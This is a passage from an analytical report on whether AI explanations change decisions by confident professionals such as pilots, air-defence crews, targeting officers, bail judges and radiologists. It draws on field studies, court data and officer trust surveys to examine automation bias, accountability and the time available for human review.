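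The absence of false activations probably mattered so much because people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. A fleet can also show within a short time that false activations are rare. A hundred jets flying once a day would complete 3,000 flights in a month, and if none had a false activation, that would rule out a rate above about one in 1,000 flights.

Each time the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) prevents a crash, the pilot can tell the squadron what happened. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They asked how the pilots' opinions had developed, how well the pilots understood the system, and what part stories and reputation had played. The study covered bases in the United States, Italy and South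 Korea. One aim, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, was to find and reduce whatever stopped pilots from trusting the system to the right degree.

Understanding the system also seems to have helped pilots trust it. ASASI credits transparency, along with visibility, consultation with pilots and repeated redesign. These all happened together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. A pilot who knows when the software will act can also predict it in flight, which is closer to Wood's dog handler than to an officer reading reasons for a recommendation. The pilot has no time to read an explanation when the ground is seconds away.

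The case is seriously limited as evidence about confident experts. Auto-GCAS acts instead of making recommendations, and the pilot's main decision is whether to tolerate having it on. It steps in when the pilot has misjudged the danger or perhaps lost consciousness, so it rarely contradicts a considered judgement, and everyone agrees that the jet should avoid a crash. Its successes are also unusually easy to recognise. By contrast, a commander whose system predicts that her plan of attack will fail has a considered view of her own, and she may never learn whether she or the system was right.

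ASASI's slides cite a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen as an example of reluctance to use available automation.

### Air defence

Air-defence crews have used decision-support systems for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) explains that the older systems typically follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. An engineer could in principle trace every result to its cause. That did not help the crews in the two best-known failures, because they had to act before anyone could trace the results.

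Kahn and colleagues present the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. But the correct data never reached the captain, so proof of the system's accuracy would have helped him little. A clear display of the aircraft's altitude over the previous minute might have been more useful.

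Some Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 made the opposite mistake by accepting their system's wrong output. Like the Vincennes crew, they had very little time. The Vincennes crew took the contact for an attacker, and the Patriot crews had been trained to trust their system, so haste may push people towards whatever they already expect more than towards or away from the machine. Two cases are far too few to establish this, but they count against the common assumption that people in a hurry simply defer to the machine.

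Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when a system had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy had varied. The same long run of correct results that persuades a sceptical pilot to trust a system could also lead an air-defence operator to stop checking its advice. Explanations might be most useful at that stage, when users already trust the system and need to notice its rare mistakes.

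### Maven and Lavender

Far less is known about how officers respond to the newer targeting systems, which learn from data. The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision and other software to find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly used it in the 2026 war against Iran to help attack thousands of targets and to bring information to senior commanders within minutes, rather than the hours or days it once took. These figures measure speed and volume, but not how many recommendations officers rejected or whether they were right to reject them.

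Lavender, an Israeli system, searched large databases and proposed people as targets in Gaza. According to early reports, officers had only seconds to decide on each person it named. Kahn and colleagues consider that account "likely incorrect". Citing a 2024 report by Dwoskin, they say Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had decided to accept under their rules of engagement.

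The two accounts imply different failures. If officers had only seconds, they could not have read an explanation, and their approval added almost nothing. If commanders had set a threshold in advance, they made the important decision before any name appeared on a screen. Suppose a commander accepts every identification in which the system is at least 95% confident, and the system's confidence is accurate. Among 1,000 people who only just pass the threshold, about 50 will be misidentified. An officer can still object to an individual file, but the commander accepted that error rate when setting the threshold.

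Both accounts could also be partly true, since commanders may have set a threshold while their subordinates hurried the checks. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that, without privileged access, it is hard to establish what part such a system played in a particular use of force. Neither account records how often officers disagreed with Lavender, so neither can show that confident officers gave up their own judgement. Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment were warier of intelligence from an AI than from a human officer, but the strikes they read about were hypothetical.

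The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 has increased these worries. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. This general warning doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school, and the strike should not count as a case of automation bias unless an investigation finds that one did. Investigators would need to learn whether software proposed the target, how old its data were, and whether anyone had evidence at the time that the building was a school.

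### Blame, rules and time

In some courts, protection from blame changed judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023) reports that before June 2011, bail judges in Kentucky saw a risk score for each defendant but no recommendation. From then on, they also received a recommendation if the score was below a cut-off. The economist Albright found that recommending leniency increased the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%, although, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, the predictions themselves had not changed.

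The recommendation gave the judges the state's view of how to treat a defendant with a given score, but no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that it reduced the judges' liability, so mistakes had less serious consequences for them. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say that she had followed the recommendation, and no explanation of the score could have given her that protection.

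Virginia's judges described the same pressure to Stevenson and Doleac. Releasing someone who reoffends hurts a judge far more than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. This may explain why sentences for sex offenders fell overall after Virginia introduced risk scores, even though the scores could only lengthen the recommended sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient.

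Fear of blame can also push judges towards severity. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain in the period just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges had not learned anything about the algorithm in those weeks, so their acceptance is weak evidence of whether they trusted it.

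People presumably also override an algorithm less often when the rules make it harder to do so. In the bail study, court staff called pretrial services officers could propose setting aside the algorithm's recommendation only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The judges, who needed nobody's permission, overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases and in both directions. The two jobs differ, so the gap may have other causes.

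Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors might check an AI's results more carefully if they had to say why they overruled them. That could help in a department where doctors dismiss all of the AI's results. But if only rejection requires a written reason, a tired doctor can avoid the paperwork by accepting the advice, whether or not it is right. A hospital could avoid this problem by asking for reasons in a random sample of all disagreements, including those in which the doctor gave way.

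Checking an AI tool's opinion takes time, whatever the rules. Doctors ask a colleague for a second opinion when they are unsure, but the hospital's tools gave an opinion on every patient, and Lebovitz and colleagues saw radiologists spend extra time even on simple cases. Hospitals often buy such tools to save time. Managers who expect that saving may press doctors to spend less time on each case, and the careful checking in the chest department would be the first thing cut.

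The same calculation applies to targeting staffs. If 20 people each work a ten-hour shift, they have 200 hours between them, which allows two hours of staff time for each of 100 targets, or 12 minutes for each of 1,000. In those 12 minutes, someone must check the location, the civilians nearby and the law, as well as the system's reasons.

Hospitals may be able to avoid some of these disagreements. In an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Topol and Rajpurkar say they think radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence" and want to give AI and radiologists separate jobs. A hospital could then use the software's track record to decide which scans to hand over, rather than resolve a disagreement over each one. Armed forces that promise human judgement over the use of force have much less room to divide the work this way. Their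 officers will still get recommendations they disagree with, and the time they have to examine the evidence will depend on how many targets their headquarters expects them to approve.

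## What professionals say would earn their trust

Researchers have asked military officers which features of an AI system would make them trust it, and commanders have publicly made their own demands. These answers and demands help show what professionals want an explanation for, but they are weak evidence of whether those professionals would change a decision.

### Rating imaginary systems

If a researcher asks officers what they want from AI, the officers can say that it should be accurate, lawful, safe and under human control, but this doesn't show how much each of these matters to them. In a conjoint survey, officers rate descriptions of whole systems. The researcher lists several features, and software picks a setting for each one independently at random. Systems described as very accurate are therefore, on average, no more lawful or better supervised than the others, so if officers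 rate them higher, accuracy is the reason.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of this kind, conducted in October 2023 with nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. The officers had high professional standing, but Lushenko did not measure their skill at any task or their confidence in any decision. He had summarised the survey two years earlier in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, so the 2026 article is not further evidence.

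The officers imagined US Army forces using a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Four of the nine features were technical: the platform, purpose, precision and degree of autonomy. Three described results: civilian deaths, soldiers saved and contribution to the mission. The last two were who regulated the technology and which other country had adopted it. Each officer rated nine systems from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

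Systems with "maximum" precision averaged 0.70 and those with "moderate" precision averaged 0.59, so the effect of precision was 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original scale.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number against 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum against moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International against none | +0.09 |
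| Autonomy | Full against shared control | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence against strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High against medium | +0.05 |

The platform and the other adopters made no meaningful difference.

Accuracy mattered much less to the officers than civilian deaths, and about as much as regulation and autonomy. But this ranking depends on the levels Lushenko chose for each factor. One officer objected to a system that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers. That is far more than 0–2 civilian deaths, while the change from "moderate" to "maximum" precision may have seemed small. The officers may also have valued precision mainly because it spares civilians, and the survey had already given them the number of civilian deaths.

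Lushenko's ranking does not include explanations because he did not vary them. In the comments he quotes, no officer asks to see a system's reasoning, but the officers were explaining their ratings of the features they had been shown. To find out whether explanations would earn their trust, he would have needed a tenth feature, such as whether the system showed its source data or only its recommendation.

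Two of the findings are less clear than the article's summary suggests. Systems under international rules averaged 0.67 and those under US rules 0.66, so having some outside rules seems to have mattered more than whose they were, although Lushenko stresses international regulation. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, above the midpoint of the scale, though he describes officers as sceptical of AI. The deadliest systems fell just below the midpoint, at 0.47. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust.

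The officers knew how each story ended, which is a more serious problem for judging whether explanations change decisions. A commander approving a strike has only a forecast of civilian deaths, and she and the system may disagree about that forecast.

### Trust, approval and behaviour

An officer can also approve of a system without trusting it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the same two colleges. Officers rated their trust in an AI technology and their support for it. Some read that it made tactical decisions and others that it made strategic ones, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a description without these details.

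Officers' trust in AI was 18.8% lower than in the baseline group when machines oversaw strategic decisions, and 10.5% lower when people did. Support for tactical AI overseen by machines was about 6.5% higher than in the baseline group, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare that the Army and Navy are building their plans around. Officers with more education trusted AI less.

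In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The Modern War Institute article reports that the cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission.

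When Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets actual advice, the cadets changed their answers less often than comparable members of the public, though that survey alone might suggest that young officers would defer to machines. The results don't contradict each other, because these were different cadets and nobody has given senior officers the same test. But they show that it is risky to predict decisions from ratings.

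Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, question the assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Lushenko discussed the findings with the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke in a US Army War College podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Lushenko said that cadets could learn to trust AI that directs soldiers in battle about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. Henschke pointed out that trusting a system is different from the system being trustworthy. If training can raise trust without any change to the system, a high trust rating may reflect the training more than the quality of the software.

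The same gap between what people say and what they do appeared among the Diner's Dilemma players, who trusted the adviser more but followed it less, and among the German ward managers, who praised explanations that barely changed how many proposals they accepted. Lushenko acknowledges that his conjoint survey left out the stress and sleep loss of a real crisis. He also warns that people in the military may express trust partly because their leaders expect it.

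An army could still learn a lot from these surveys about which systems its officers will object to buying, but it could not use them to predict how often a colonel who is sure that a building is a school would accept an AI recommendation to strike it.

### What commanders and institutions ask for

In March 2026 Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, one of India's deputy chiefs of army staff, said of military AI that "the black box has to become a glass box." His reasons, as The New Indian Express reports them, concern commanders' responsibility for their decisions and have little to do with persuading reluctant commanders. A commander who ignores a recommendation may lose the target and have to answer for it later, while one who follows a wrong recommendation is still morally responsible for the deaths, because the system "cannot provide a moral buffer".

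Shinghal described a system that detects movement, treats it as enemy troops and recommends a strike, but has no data on the civilians being evacuated through the area. He wants the commander to ask what information the system lacks. The evacuation is a decisive missing fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and a display showing that the system relied on movement alone would help the commander notice that something was missing.

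Shinghal also said that a system with 90% accuracy is too dangerous to act automatically. But human approval makes it safer only if the commander has information that helps her identify the 10% of recommendations that are wrong.

One of the war college officers set a higher bar of more than 95% accuracy for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". A developer would need about 60 cases in a row without an error to support that figure with 95% confidence.

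Some of Shinghal's other demands are unrelated to explanations. He wants commanders to have enough time to decide and the power to override or abort, and he wants India to control the data, models, networks and hardware. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports that Finnish students on the General Staff Officer Course, surveyed in 2023 and 2025, strongly supported AI for demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved.

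The US Air Force is relying more on training and testing. It plans to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with them. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that experts worry about fast and reckless enemy agents that may not have the same oversight. Fear of such an enemy could leave American officers with less time to read an explanation.

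Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, has a plan dated 1 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, the command wants authoritative data sources and measures of trustworthiness, and it will enter every use of AI in a central register. The measures could give an officer the track record she needs if she receives them as error rates for particular kinds of cases. She would learn little more from a single "trustworthy" label than the West Point cadets learned from "extensively tested". Making officers comfortable with a system is also a poor goal on its own, because people can become comfortable with a bad one.

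*DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force also plans to teach all personnel basic AI literacy. A short introduction might make some of them worse at using AI, because in the nine-country study by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew a little about AI tended to follow an algorithm too readily.

Training in a particular system's limits should be safer. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the Biden administration announced in February 2023, calls for such training. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that the declaration also refers to automation bias. An officer who learned in advance that a system receives no information about evacuations could use that knowledge in seconds, without reading anything on the screen. Such training provides part of what an explanation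 would, but before the recommendation arrives, much as Wood's dog handler learns what to expect from the dog.

### If explanations do not change decisions

If better experiments showed that explanations almost never change what confident experts decide, an army or hospital that had paid for explanations to win over its sceptics would have wasted its money. Some of the other reasons for wanting explanations would still hold.

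Checking for errors is the hardest of these uses to defend if explanations don't change decisions, because an expert can catch an error in time only by rejecting a recommendation she would otherwise have accepted. But an unchanged acceptance rate would not prove that explanations have no effect on decisions. Experts may accept the same share of recommendations but choose better ones, as Hood's professionals perhaps did.

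Explanations could also help someone else find the error later. If the commander in Shinghal's example approves the strike, an engineer who reads the stored explanation may notice that the system labels every moving group as troops, and could correct it before the next recommendation. Explanations can be useful in this way even if they never change a commander's mind, provided that the army keeps the records and the explanations show what the system relied on.

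To establish who is accountable for a wrong strike, investigators need to know whether the system lacked the facts, displayed them badly, or displayed them clearly to a commander who ignored them. A stored copy of the source data would help them find out which. It would also help the families of the dead, or a court, challenge the decision.

However, this can be unfair to the commander. If she had ten seconds to read three pages of data on a screen, the record would still show that the warning was in front of her, and she would be blamed for missing it. Shinghal's demand for adequate time is therefore as important as his demand for a glass box.

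Professionals also have to explain decisions to other people. A doctor may need to tell a patient why she is changing a dose, and a ward manager may need to tell a nurse why he has lost a shift. An AI's explanation could make those conversations easier without affecting the decision. The German managers may have liked the explanations partly for this reason, although the experiment didn't test it.

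Professionals would also still want explanations to help them defend their decisions afterwards, but this reason deserves the least sympathy. A fluent explanation can help an officer defend a careless strike as easily as a careful one, protecting her from blame as recommendations protected Kentucky's bail judges. Lushenko suggests that congressional approval of military AI may also help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. The officers in his conjoint survey who favoured such approval tended to trust AI more, though that result was only weakly significant.

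It is harder to excuse a bad decision with source data than with written reasons, because an investigator can compare the data with what was really there. An army could also have the officer record her view of the target, and her reasons for it, before she sees the recommendation. An investigator could then compare her account with the system's, and the army would learn how often its officers change their minds after seeing a recommendation.
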